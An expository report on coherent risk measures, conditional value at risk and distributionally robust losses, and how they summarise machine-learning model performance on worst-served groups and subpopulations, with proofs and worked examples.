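# Coherent risk measures, distributionally robust losses and the evaluation of fairness

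## Average loss, group loss and the need for a cautious summary

A coherent risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one cautious number, usually above the average. Mathematicians working on finance set out the axioms for such rules in the 1990s, with banks and their regulators in mind. A distributionally robust loss, a concept from operations research (the mathematical study of decisions), is the largest expected loss over a chosen set of probability distributions. The two are mathematically equivalent, and researchers on fairness in machine learning now use both to judge how well a model works for the people it serves worst.

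### Losses, groups and subpopulations

Here a model is any rule that takes the features of a case and returns a prediction, such as a transcript of a recording, a diagnosis from an X-ray or a dose of a drug. Its loss on a case is a number that is larger the worse the prediction is. For a diagnosis, the simplest loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average loss is the error rate. For a dose, it might be the squared distance between the predicted dose and the right one. The expected loss is the average over the whole population of cases, E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where f is the model, X the features, Y the right answer and ℓ the loss. Ordinary training adjusts the model to make this number small, and an ordinary test score estimates it from a sample.

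Now split the population into K groups that do not overlap, with shares p₁, …, p_K and average losses L₁, …, L_K. Then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K.

Williamson and Menon (2019) start from this identity in *Fairness risk measures*, where they apply financial risk measures to group losses. Each group counts in proportion to its share of the population, so the average loss can be low even when one group is badly served. For example, if the loss of a group that makes up 2% of the population rises by 0.50, the expected loss rises by 0.01.

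In speech recognition, for example, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in many accents. The loss was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Error rates on Mainstream US English were often close to zero. For each set, the paper compared the standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. Averaged over the systems, the difference ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against Southern British) to 26 (Vietnamese English against Mainstream US English), and it shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results inflates these differences slightly, because a maximum over as many as 22 accents also picks up noise,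 but noise is unlikely to explain a difference of 26 points.

Standard test scores would give little warning of this. VoxPopuli, one of the corpora developers use, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, including 29 hours of accented English. If the error rate on those 29 hours rose by 50 percentage points, the rate over the whole corpus would rise by less than one point. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, and 12 of them took any account of accents.

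In an invented example used for the later calculations, a model serves five groups, A to E, each 20% of the population, with average losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. The expected loss is 0.20. Groups A to D have lower losses than this, while group E's loss is three times as high and contributes 0.12 of the 0.20.

A group in this sense is a named part of the population, such as an age band or a combination of sex and race. A subpopulation need not have a name. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define it through mixtures. A distribution Q is a subpopulation of the population P, with share a, if

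P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. In words, one can draw a case from P by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability a, then drawing from Q on heads and from Q′ on tails. Group E is a subpopulation with share 0.20. Groups D and E together form one with share 0.40 and average loss 0.375. All of E plus a random quarter of D also qualifies, with share 0.25 and average loss 0.51, though nobody would think of it as a group.

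The wider notion is useful because a group's loss is itself an average. If half of group E had a loss of 1.00 and the other half 0.20, the group's average of 0.60 would describe neither half, and the worse-off half, a tenth of the population, would have a much higher loss than any in the list of group losses. This is usually called hidden stratification, a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

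In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found that a low average loss hid a much higher loss in one subgroup. They studied a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87, an average loss of 0.13. Accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women, and the lowest in any named group was 0.80, for patients with fluid in the lungs. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 subgroups, based on the model's predictions and numerical descriptions of the images. In one of these subgroups, accuracy was only 0.61. The model flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts there but also about 98% of the normal ones, so its predictions gave almost no information about which hearts were enlarged.

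That result needs some care because the clustering had access to the model's own predictions. The main feature of the worst subgroup is that the model tends to predict "yes" in it, so it is more a region of the model's behaviour than a kind of patient. The overall figures give a simpler reason for caution. Across the whole test set, the model detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Patients with the condition are also a subpopulation, and the model missed more than half of them despite an accuracy of 0.87.

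Quantiles describe the spread of losses without reference to groups. The q-quantile is the smallest value such that at least a share q of cases have losses at or below it. If every member of the five groups had exactly the group's average loss, the median (the 0.5-quantile) would be 0.10 and the 0.75-quantile would be 0.15. Neither would change if group E's loss rose from 0.60 to 0.90, because a quantile marks where the bad tail begins and does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share of losses, so it does reflect their size.

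### Equal service and the worst service

Someone who asks whether a model is fair may want to know whether it serves all groups equally well, or how badly it does on the part of the population it serves worst. A model can do well on one of these criteria and very badly on the other. The table compares the model from the running example with three others that serve the same five groups.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Largest group loss | Parity gap (largest minus smallest) |
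|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Even | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Levelled down | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Better for everyone | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.156 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The running example and the even model have the same average loss, and real models can also match on average loss but differ on a group. Li and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images that had the same accuracy (61%) and the same average loss (2.78) on images from before 2014. On images of Africa from 2016 to 2018, one had an average loss of 3.08 and the other 5.41. The later dates explain some of that gap but not most of it, since the two models' average losses on all the later images were 2.84 and 3.50.

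The parity gap has the opposite problem. It is zero for the levelled-down model, which makes four groups much worse off and does nothing for the fifth. It is also larger for the last model than for the running example, even though the last model is better for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses "levelling down" to mean degrading performance for better-served groups merely to reduce a disparity. Developers can do this unintentionally. When an algorithm equalises recall (the share of true cases that a model identifies) with the smallest possible loss of accuracy, the optimal solution raises recall for the worse-served groups but also lowers it for the better-served ones.

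Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, argue on these grounds for minimising the largest group loss instead. Their example is a model that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned are disadvantaged, so extra errors on one group of them would take nothing from privileged families and would benefit nobody. A short proof supports the argument. Suppose a model gives every group the same loss g. The minimax model, which has the smallest possible largest group loss among models in the same class, then gives no group a loss above g. The proof assumes that a developer can find the minimax model. Diana and colleagues have an efficient method for problems such as least-squares regression but rely on heuristics for classification error.

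The largest group loss ignores every group but one, so it is 0.60 for both the running example and the levelled-down model. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes that the same problem arises in training. With more than two groups, many models can share the smallest possible largest loss but differ widely in their other group losses. The paper proposes minimising the second-largest group loss among those models, and so on down the list. The largest loss also does not show whether a task is hard for everyone or the model fails one group in particular. The parity gap does show this, which helps an evaluator decide what to repair. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses another option, a fixed threshold that every group must reach, whatever the differences above it.

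Coherent risk measures mainly address how the worst-served part of the population fares. They provide summaries between the mean, which can hide a small group's losses, and the maximum, which ignores every group except the one with the highest loss.

### Three literatures

The finance literature began because regulators and banks needed a number for the downside risk of a financial position to decide how much capital should back it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that such a number should have and called measures with all four "coherent". Roughly, pooling risks never adds to them, larger losses never give a smaller number, a sure extra loss adds exactly its own amount, and doubling the losses doubles the number. They checked methods then in use against these properties, including the rules of American securities regulators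 and methods based on quantiles, and showed that coherent measures can be obtained quite generally from scenarios. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit the 1999 paper with starting the theory, which has since spread into economics and statistics.

Operations researchers arrived at worst-case expectations earlier and by a different route. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programs, which choose the decision with the best expected result under a known probability distribution. The distribution is seldom known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the response to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller choosing how much stock to buy while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the decision that does best under the least favourable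 distribution with that mean and variance. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues instead used neighbourhoods, which contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, typically the one observed in the data. Kuhn and colleagues call the set of distributions an "ambiguity set", while others call it an "uncertainty set" or, in finance, a "risk envelope". This report uses "uncertainty set" for all of them.

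Most early formal definitions of group fairness in machine learning required some form of statistical independence. Demographic parity (2012) requires a model's predictions to be independent of group membership. Equalised odds (2016) requires this only among cases with the same true answer. A 2017 definition requires equal error rates in all groups, which extends easily to comparing average losses of any kind. Williamson and Menon then applied risk measures from finance to fairness. Martinez and colleagues later proposed minimising the largest group loss in classification, and Diana and colleagues took up this idea.

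The three literatures are connected because every coherent risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition is the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, and every such largest expected loss is a coherent risk measure. When the set consists of all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the population, the largest expected loss is CVaR, the average of the worst α share of losses.

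A version of the dual representation for finitely many outcomes predates the term "coherent". Ang, Sun and Yao note in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* that it was in the statistical literature by 1981, in Peter Huber's work on robust statistics. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes how some researchers derive a risk measure from an uncertainty set, while others start from a risk measure and work out which uncertainty set it implies.

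### The meaning of α

The letter α can be confusing because papers define it differently. Here it means the tail mass, which is the fraction of the population, taken from those with the worst losses, whose losses are averaged. A smaller α gives a more cautious measure, and α = 1 gives the ordinary mean. Li and colleagues use this convention, so their formula for CVaR contains the factor 1/α. Williamson and Menon, and also Ang and colleagues, use α for 1 minus the tail mass, so their formulas contain 1/(1 − α) and become more cautious as α approaches 1. Formulas from such papers are rewritten below with α as the tail mass.

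Misreading α can change a verdict. If α = 0.20 is the tail mass, CVaR for the five group losses is the average over the worst fifth, which is group E's 0.60. A reader who takes α as the quantile level would average over the worst four fifths, groups B to E, and get 0.2375, barely above the mean. Checking the convention once per paper may not be enough. Williamson and Menon define CVaR as the average of losses above the α-quantile, but their formula for n groups of equal size averages the nα largest group losses, which is correct only if α is the tail mass.

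## Conditional value at risk as the worst average over a subpopulation

Conditional value at risk is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile. It has three equivalent standard formulas. The first averages the highest losses, and the second minimises an expression over a threshold. The third takes the largest average loss over subpopulations of a given size, which lets us interpret the tail of the loss distribution in terms of groups of people.

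### Three formulas

Write L for the loss on a case drawn at random from the population P, and q(u) for the u-quantile of L. With α as the tail mass, the average of the top α share of losses is

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫ q(1 − t) dt, with t running from 0 to α.

The second formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the paper that gave the measure its name:

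CVaR_α(L) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) E[(L − η)₊] }.

Here η is a threshold, and (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expectation counts only the part of each loss above the threshold. The third formula uses the mixture definition of a subpopulation:

CVaR_α(L) = largest E_Q[L] over all Q such that P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α.

Suppose that α = 0.3 and that every member of the five groups in the running example has exactly their group's average loss. The worst 30% of the population then consists of group E and half of group D, with an average loss of (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15)/0.3 = 0.45. In the second formula, only group E exceeds the threshold when η = 0.15. It does so by 0.45, so the expression equals 0.15 + (0.2 × 0.45)/0.3 = 0.45. Other thresholds give larger values, such as 0.467 at η = 0.20 and 0.50 at η = 0.30.

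| Tail mass α | Worst subpopulation | CVaR | Thresholds η that reach the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Any half of E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | E | 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| 0.3 | E and half of D | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | D and E | 0.375 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 0.8 | B, C, D and E | 0.2375 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 1 | Everyone | 0.20 | 0.05 or less |

### Why the formulas agree

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a loss distribution without jumps, which rules out the running example. The following argument does not need that assumption.

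Let w be the density ratio of Q to P, which is the weight Q gives a case divided by the weight P gives it. If P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α, then aQ cannot exceed P, so w ≤ 1/a ≤ 1/α. For example, if a subpopulation makes up at least a fifth of the population, no case has more than five times the weight in the subpopulation that it has under P.

The converse also holds. Given any Q with w ≤ 1/α, and α below 1, set Q′ = (P − αQ)/(1 − α). This is never negative, because αQ never exceeds P, and its total weight is 1. It is therefore a probability distribution, and P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′. (If α = 1, then w cannot exceed 1 and must average 1, so Q is P itself.) Being a subpopulation with share at least α is thus the same condition as having a density ratio of at most 1/α, an equivalence that Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*,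 use to interpret CVaR. The third formula becomes

largest E[wL] subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

Now take any such w and any threshold η. Because w averages to 1,

E[wL] = η + E[w(L − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[(L − η)₊].

The inequality holds because replacing L − η by its positive part cannot lower the expectation, and raising w to its cap after that cannot lower it either. So the average loss of a subpopulation is at most the expression in the second formula, whatever the threshold.

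We now need one subpopulation and one threshold for which the two sides are equal. Let η be the (1 − α)-quantile, q. Set w = 1/α on every case with a loss above q and w = 0 on every case with a loss below q. On cases with a loss of exactly q, choose w so that its average over the whole population is 1. A value between 0 and 1/α always works, because at most a share α of the population lies above q and at least a share α lies at or above it. With these weights, w(L − q) equals (L − q)₊/α on every case, and the inequality becomes an equality. The largest average and the smallest threshold expression are therefore equal. Since these weights restrict the average to the worst share α of the population, it is the average in the first formula.

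The proof gives an evaluator upper and lower bounds on CVaR_α. Any threshold gives an upper bound on the average loss of every subpopulation with share α or more, so a badly guessed threshold can overstate CVaR_α but cannot understate it. The average loss of any such subpopulation is a lower bound. A named group with share at least α therefore cannot have an average loss above CVaR_α, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it, though a smaller group can.

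### When the cut falls inside a group

At α = 0.3 the quantile is 0.15, the loss of everyone in group D, and the cut falls inside that group. The worst subpopulation gives members of E a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33, and members of D half as much. Including a random half of D at full weight has the same effect. Li and colleagues use a simpler formula for the worst subpopulation, which gives weight 1/α to every case at or above the quantile. This is exact only when no share of the population has a loss equal to the quantile. In this example the weights would average 1.33 instead of 1.

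For the same reason, CVaR can differ from the average of losses beyond the quantile. At α = 0.3, the average of losses at or above 0.15 is 0.375, and the average of losses strictly above it is 0.60, while CVaR is 0.45. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, express CVaR as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the losses strictly above it, here ⅓ × 0.15 + ⅔ × 0.60. They point out that both simpler averages jump as α changes, while CVaR changes continuously. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, found that most definitions agree for continuous losses, but that a careless definition can fail the coherence axioms when the distribution has jumps.

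Each of the n cases in a test set carries a share 1/n of the total, so the worst share α may not contain a whole number of cases. With six cases and α = 5/12, it contains two and a half. The exact CVaR gives weight 2/5 to each of the two highest losses and 1/5 to the third. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a common shortcut that rounds the number of cases up, here to three, and weights their losses equally. The difference is negligible when the tail contains hundreds of cases.

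A more serious difficulty is that when each loss is either 0 or 1, CVaR contains no more information than the error rate. If a classifier's error rate is e, the worst subpopulation contains as many errors as possible, so CVaR is e/α, or 1 if e is at least α. The chest X-ray model with an average loss of 0.13 has a CVaR of 0.65 at α = 0.2, and so does every other classifier with the same accuracy, whether its errors are concentrated in one kind of patient or spread evenly across all patients. To find out whom the errors affect, an evaluator has to average the losses over groups, or over people who share chosen attributes, before computing CVaR.

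### From the mean to the largest loss

At α = 1, the cap on the density ratio is 1, so no reweighting is possible and CVaR is the mean. As α falls, the cap rises, the set of admissible subpopulations grows, and CVaR rises or stays the same. As α goes to 0, CVaR approaches the largest loss, or more exactly the smallest number that losses exceed with probability zero. In the running example, CVaR reaches this limit of 0.60 at α = 0.2 and stays there for smaller α.

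The two extremes of α correspond to older ways of handling uncertainty, expectation and worst-case analysis. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that expectations suit long-run operations in which ups and downs can safely average out, but that nobody would accept a building that is safe only on average. Pure worst-case analysis considers only the worst outcomes, however improbable, and may leave a designer with no feasible option. An α between the extremes sets how small a part of the population can be and still count.

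The density cap also lets us bound a subpopulation's average loss using the overall mean. When losses cannot be negative, E[wL] is at most E[L]/α, so if the mean is 0.20, no half of the population has an average loss above 0.40. For a subpopulation of 5%, the bound is 4, which is useless if losses never exceed 1.

### A search over one number

To compute CVaR for a finished model, an evaluator can sort the losses and average the highest. Training is harder because each change to the model can change which cases are worst. With the third formula, a developer would have to find the worst distribution for each candidate model by choosing a weight for every case in the data. The threshold formula replaces those weights with a single number, η. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising CVaR over models is equivalent to minimising η + (1/α) E[(L − η)₊] over the model and η together. The best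 η also gives the quantile.

The formula also preserves convexity. A convex function has no local minimum that is worse than its global one, so standard methods can find the best solution. If the loss on each case is convex in the model's parameters, as squared error is for linear regression, the joint expression is convex as well. Quantiles lack this property, and minimising one can leave an algorithm stuck at a poor local minimum. For a sample of n losses the expression is

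η + (1/(nα)) Σ (Lᵢ − η)₊,

and when the losses are linear in the decision, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem, it becomes a linear program. Each term (Lᵢ − η)₊ turns into an auxiliary variable that must be at least 0 and at least Lᵢ − η. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee of a global minimum does not extend to them, though the objective is still an average over cases for any fixed η.

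Minimising CVaR can also distort predicted probabilities, because it ignores differences among losses below the threshold. Löhr and colleagues give an example with two outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. But the forecast that minimises the expected excess over a loss threshold of 0.5 is about 0.61 and 0.39. Understating the probability of the likely outcome reduces the loss when the less likely one occurs. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities, for instance to tell a patient the chance of a disease, would have to correct for this distortion.

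### Sampling error

An estimate of CVaR depends mainly on the cases in the tail, and a test set of size n has only about nα of them. For losses between 0 and B, *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) puts the ordinary statistical error at the order of B/√(nα). Ten thousand test cases with α = 0.01 therefore give roughly the precision of an ordinary average over 100 cases. At α = 0.05, estimating CVaR as precisely as a mean takes about twenty times as much data.

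Unbounded losses such as squared error can be worse, because a few enormous values may dominate the tail. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the expectation of L raised to the power 1 + λ is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. Their bound on the error is of order

(1/α) n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

with further factors for the complexity of the class of models. At λ = 1, when the variance is finite, the error shrinks like 1/√n, and cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At λ = ½ it takes 1,000 times as much. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. The factor 1/α is harsher than the 1/√α for bounded losses because a smaller tail can contain larger losses as well as fewer cases.

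The threshold is itself an estimate, which adds an error that ordinary averages do not have. Mulumudi and colleagues separate this error from the error in averaging the tail. The threshold error is usually of smaller order, but it grows when few losses lie near the threshold, because the data then give little information about where the tail begins.

They also prove that changing a single observation can reverse which of two models has the lower estimated CVaR, even when one is truly better. The result is for a specially constructed heavy-tailed distribution, and the probability they guarantee is small. It shrinks with sample size as n^(−λ)/(log n)², which is about one in 10,000 for n = 10,000 and λ = ½, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. For most model comparisons, the shortage of tail cases is a larger concern.

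### Contaminated data

The cap of 1/α also limits how much one bad record can change the estimate. In a sample of n cases, no case has a weight above 1/(nα), so changing one loss between 0 and B moves the estimated CVaR by at most B/(nα), and never by more than B, while it moves the mean by B/n. Mansouri shows that the CVaR bound is exact with a sample in which every loss is 0 until one becomes B. If 1% of a test set has wrong labels and the loss runs from 0 to 1, the errors can shift the mean by up to 0.01 and CVaR at α = 0.05 by up to 0.20. The larger shift is a realistic concern because an accurate model's predictions will differ from the wrong labels, which gives those cases high losses and puts them in the tail.

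For heavy-tailed losses, Mulumudi and colleagues find that changing a share ε of the distribution can move CVaR by an amount of order (1/α) ε^(λ/(1+λ)). With finite variance (λ = 1), 1% contamination contributes a factor of 0.1 to the bound. The bound assumes that the contaminated losses satisfy the same moment condition; without such a condition, a single record can make CVaR arbitrarily large. They propose dividing the sample into blocks, capping the extreme losses, and taking the median of the block averages. This method achieves the best possible rate in theory, but they acknowledge that it is not directly practical for models with many parameters.

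Another approach discards the highest losses. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study regressions that minimise the average loss between two quantiles. They show that, under their regularity conditions, a small change in the data distribution always leads to a small change in the fitted model if and only if the method trims the very top of the loss distribution. To prove that trimming is necessary, they place a tiny share of the data at a remote point that only a very different model can fit. The loss there is so large that the fitted model has to move towards that point. Ordinary regression on the average loss has the same weakness as CVaR.

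Trimming has a serious drawback for fairness, because it can remove the group with the highest losses. In the running example, trimming the top fifth of losses removes group E. The worst remaining cases that make up a fifth of the original population are then group D, with a loss of 0.15. The trimmed measure is also no longer convex and can no longer be read as the worst average over a subpopulation. Sarykalin and colleagues argue that ignoring extreme losses helps when the data describe them badly and is dangerous when they are real. The losses alone don't show which is the case, since a mislabelled record and a badly served patient can have the same loss. With 10,000 test cases and α = 0.01, though, only about 100 records determine the result, so someone could check them by hand.

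## Why every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation

The subpopulation formula for CVaR is one case of the general equivalence between coherent risk measures and worst-case expectations. Writing a coherent measure as a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions requires a continuity condition. With finitely many outcomes, this condition holds automatically, and the proof uses little more than the axioms.

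### The four axioms

A risk measure ρ assigns a number ρ(L) to an uncertain loss L. It is coherent if it meets the four conditions below for all losses L and M. The examples use CVaR at α = 0.3, which is 0.45 for the running example's group losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | ρ(tL + (1 − t)M) ≤ tρ(L) + (1 − t)ρ(M) for t between 0 and 1 | A model with the same five losses in reverse order also has a CVaR of 0.45; averaging the two models' losses group by group gives 0.325 |
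| Monotonicity | ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) if L ≤ M in every case | Lowering the losses to 0.00, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.58 gives 0.42 |
| Translation equivariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any constant c | Adding 0.10 to every loss gives 0.55 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(cL) = cρ(L) for any c > 0 | Doubling every loss gives 0.90 |

If a developer tosses a coin for each case to decide which of two models handles it, each group's expected loss is the average of its losses under the two models. By the convexity axiom, the resulting risk is at most the average of the two models' risks. Li and colleagues interpret the axiom to mean that extra errors matter more when a model is already doing badly. This is true when one group's losses rise relative to the others', but not when all groups' losses rise equally, because under translation equivariance a uniform increase of 0.10 adds the same amount to the risk at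 any starting level.

The parity gap fails two of the axioms. It rises in the monotonicity example, although every group is better off, and it doesn't change when every group's loss goes up by 0.10.

The original finance axioms use subadditivity, ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M), instead of the convexity in the table. The two are equivalent under positive homogeneity. Convexity implies subadditivity because ρ(L + M) = 2ρ(½L + ½M), and convexity bounds the right-hand side by ρ(L) + ρ(M). Finance papers tend to write X for a gain, so −X in their formulas corresponds to L here.

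Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four axioms. Föllmer and Weber find it questionable that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable financial position stays acceptable however much a bank scales it up. The axiom is easier to accept for prediction losses, where it mostly concerns units. Reporting error rates in percent, for example, shouldn't change which model looks safer. Someone who thinks that doubling a dosing error more than doubles the harm can choose a loss that reflects this, such as squared error.

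### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are N possible outcomes. A loss is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_N), and a distribution is a list of nonnegative weights q = (q₁, …, q_N) that sum to 1. The expected loss under q is q·x = q₁x₁ + … + q_N x_N.

The easier half starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions and defines ρ(x) as the largest q·x over 𝒬. All four axioms follow:

- If x ≤ y in every outcome, then q·x ≤ q·y for every q, because the weights are nonnegative. The largest expectation for x therefore can't exceed the largest for y.
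- Adding c to every loss adds c to every expectation, because the weights sum to 1.
- Multiplying every loss by c > 0 multiplies every expectation by c.
- For any q in 𝒬, the expectation of tx + (1 − t)y is t(q·x) + (1 − t)(q·y), which is at most tρ(x) + (1 − t)ρ(y). This bound holds for every q, so it holds for the largest expectation, which is convexity.

For the other half, suppose ρ satisfies the axioms and fix a loss x. We want a distribution q under which the expected loss q·x equals ρ(x) and the expectation q·y of any other loss y is at most ρ(y).

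A convex function that is finite everywhere has, at each point, a tangent plane that nowhere rises above its graph. So there are weights q with

ρ(y) ≥ ρ(x) + q·(y − x) for every y.

Since ρ is homogeneous, taking y = 2x gives 2ρ(x) ≥ ρ(x) + q·x, so ρ(x) ≥ q·x. Similarly, taking y = ½x gives ½ρ(x) ≥ ρ(x) − ½q·x, so q·x ≥ ρ(x). Hence q·x = ρ(x), and the inequality reduces to ρ(y) ≥ q·y for every y.

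It remains to show that q is a probability distribution. Homogeneity gives ρ(0) = 2ρ(0), so ρ(0) = 0. Let y be −1 on outcome i and 0 on all the others. By monotonicity, −qᵢ = q·y ≤ ρ(y) ≤ ρ(0) = 0, so no weight is negative. If y is instead the constant 1, translation equivariance gives ρ(y) = 1, so the weights sum to at most 1. For the constant −1, ρ(y) = −1, so minus the sum is at most −1 and the weights sum to at least 1.

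Such a q exists for every loss x. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions with q·y ≤ ρ(y) for every y. No member of 𝒬 gives x an expected loss above ρ(x), and at least one reaches it, so

ρ(x) = max { q·x : q in 𝒬 }.

In the running example, the five groups are the outcomes. At α = 0.3 the tangent weights are 0 for A, B and C, ⅓ for D and ⅔ for E, which are the groups' shares of the worst subpopulation. Each weight is also the slope of CVaR with respect to that group's loss, so CVaR rises by 0.02 if group E's loss rises by 0.03 and stays the same if group A's loss changes slightly.

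Ang and colleagues give the same explicit formula for 𝒬 in a more general setting. An evaluator can use it to find how much weight a measure can give a group without knowing how the measure was derived. For a hypothetical model with a loss of 1 on that group and 0 elsewhere, ρ equals the largest weight that any distribution in 𝒬 gives the group. For CVaR at α = 0.3 and a group that makes up a fifth of the population, this weight is ⅔.

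Monotonicity and translation equivariance also limit the effect of measurement error on a risk measure. If two lists of losses x and y differ by at most δ in every outcome, then x ≤ y + δ, so ρ(x) ≤ ρ(y) + δ. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so ρ(x) and ρ(y) differ by at most δ. Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, use this to show that ρ is always continuous when there are finitely many outcomes. If an evaluator knows every group's loss to within 0.02, they also know any coherent measure of the group losses to within 0.02.

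Chouzenoux and colleagues apply the equivalence to training. As with CVaR, minimising ρ over models is a convex problem whenever the loss on each case is convex in the model's parameters. Averaging two models' parameters then gives a loss on each case no higher than the average of the two models' losses. By the monotonicity axiom, the risk of the averaged model is no higher than the risk of those averaged losses. By the convexity axiom, that risk is no higher than the average of the two models' risks.

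The proof also shows what each axiom contributes. Without monotonicity some weights could be negative, so that a higher loss for some group would lower the measured risk; the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation has this defect. Without positive homogeneity the result is a convex risk measure, which has the form

ρ(x) = max over q of { q·x − penalty(q) }.

*Convex and coherent risk measures*, by Föllmer and Schied, represents both classes as the worst case, over probability distributions, of expected loss minus a penalty. A larger penalty makes a distribution count less. In a coherent measure the penalty is either zero or infinite, so the measure is the worst-case expected loss over the distributions with zero penalty.

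### Infinitely many outcomes

If losses can take a continuum of values, or cases can differ in endlessly many ways, the four axioms alone aren't enough. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, extended the theorem to bounded losses on any probability space with a reference distribution P. He proved that a coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(L) = largest E_Q[L] over Q in 𝒬,

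with every Q in 𝒬 dominated by P, if and only if it has what mathematicians call the Fatou property. That property is a form of lower semicontinuity. If a sequence of losses with a common bound converges to L, then ρ(L) is no larger than the limit of their risks (the lower limit, if the risks themselves don't settle down). In other words, a risk can't be missing from every approximation and then appear in the limit.

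A simple example shows why the theorem needs this property. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and P gives outcome n probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let ρ(L) be the upper limit of the losses as n grows, which is the largest value that infinitely many of them equal or come arbitrarily close to. This ρ satisfies all four axioms but lacks the property. A constant loss of 1 has risk 1, but a loss of 1 on the first n outcomes and 0 afterwards has risk 0, however large n is. This ρ is not the worst-case expectation over any set of distributions, because a loss of 1 on any single outcome has risk 0. Every distribution in the set would therefore have to give each outcome probability 0, and its probabilities would sum to 0 instead of 1.

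Delbaen gives a weaker theorem for such measures. It uses "finitely additive" probabilities, which must add up correctly over finitely many events but need not do so over infinitely many. He warns that the interpretation of these objects as probabilities "should be used with care". He also shows that a measure can lack the Fatou property even when its set contains P.

Continuity is easier to guarantee for losses that may be unbounded but have a finite mean square, such as many regression errors. Ang and colleagues use a 2006 theorem of Ruszczyński and Shapiro, which shows that a coherent measure is continuous if it is finite for all such losses. The upper-limit measure doesn't contradict this theorem, because it is infinite for some of these losses, for instance when outcome n has a loss of n.

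Domination means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under every Q in the set. This lets us describe each Q by a density ratio w and write its expected loss as E[wL]. It also limits what the worst case can cover. If a hospital treats only adults and P describes its patients, no dominated distribution includes a child. Even the most cautious measure can only reweight the adults, so it gives no information about how the model performs on children.

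Delbaen notes that regulators, insurers and their clients may disagree about the probabilities in P, and argues that the theorem requires them to agree only on which events are possible. A particular measure such as CVaR still depends on the probabilities, because they determine who is in the worst 5%.

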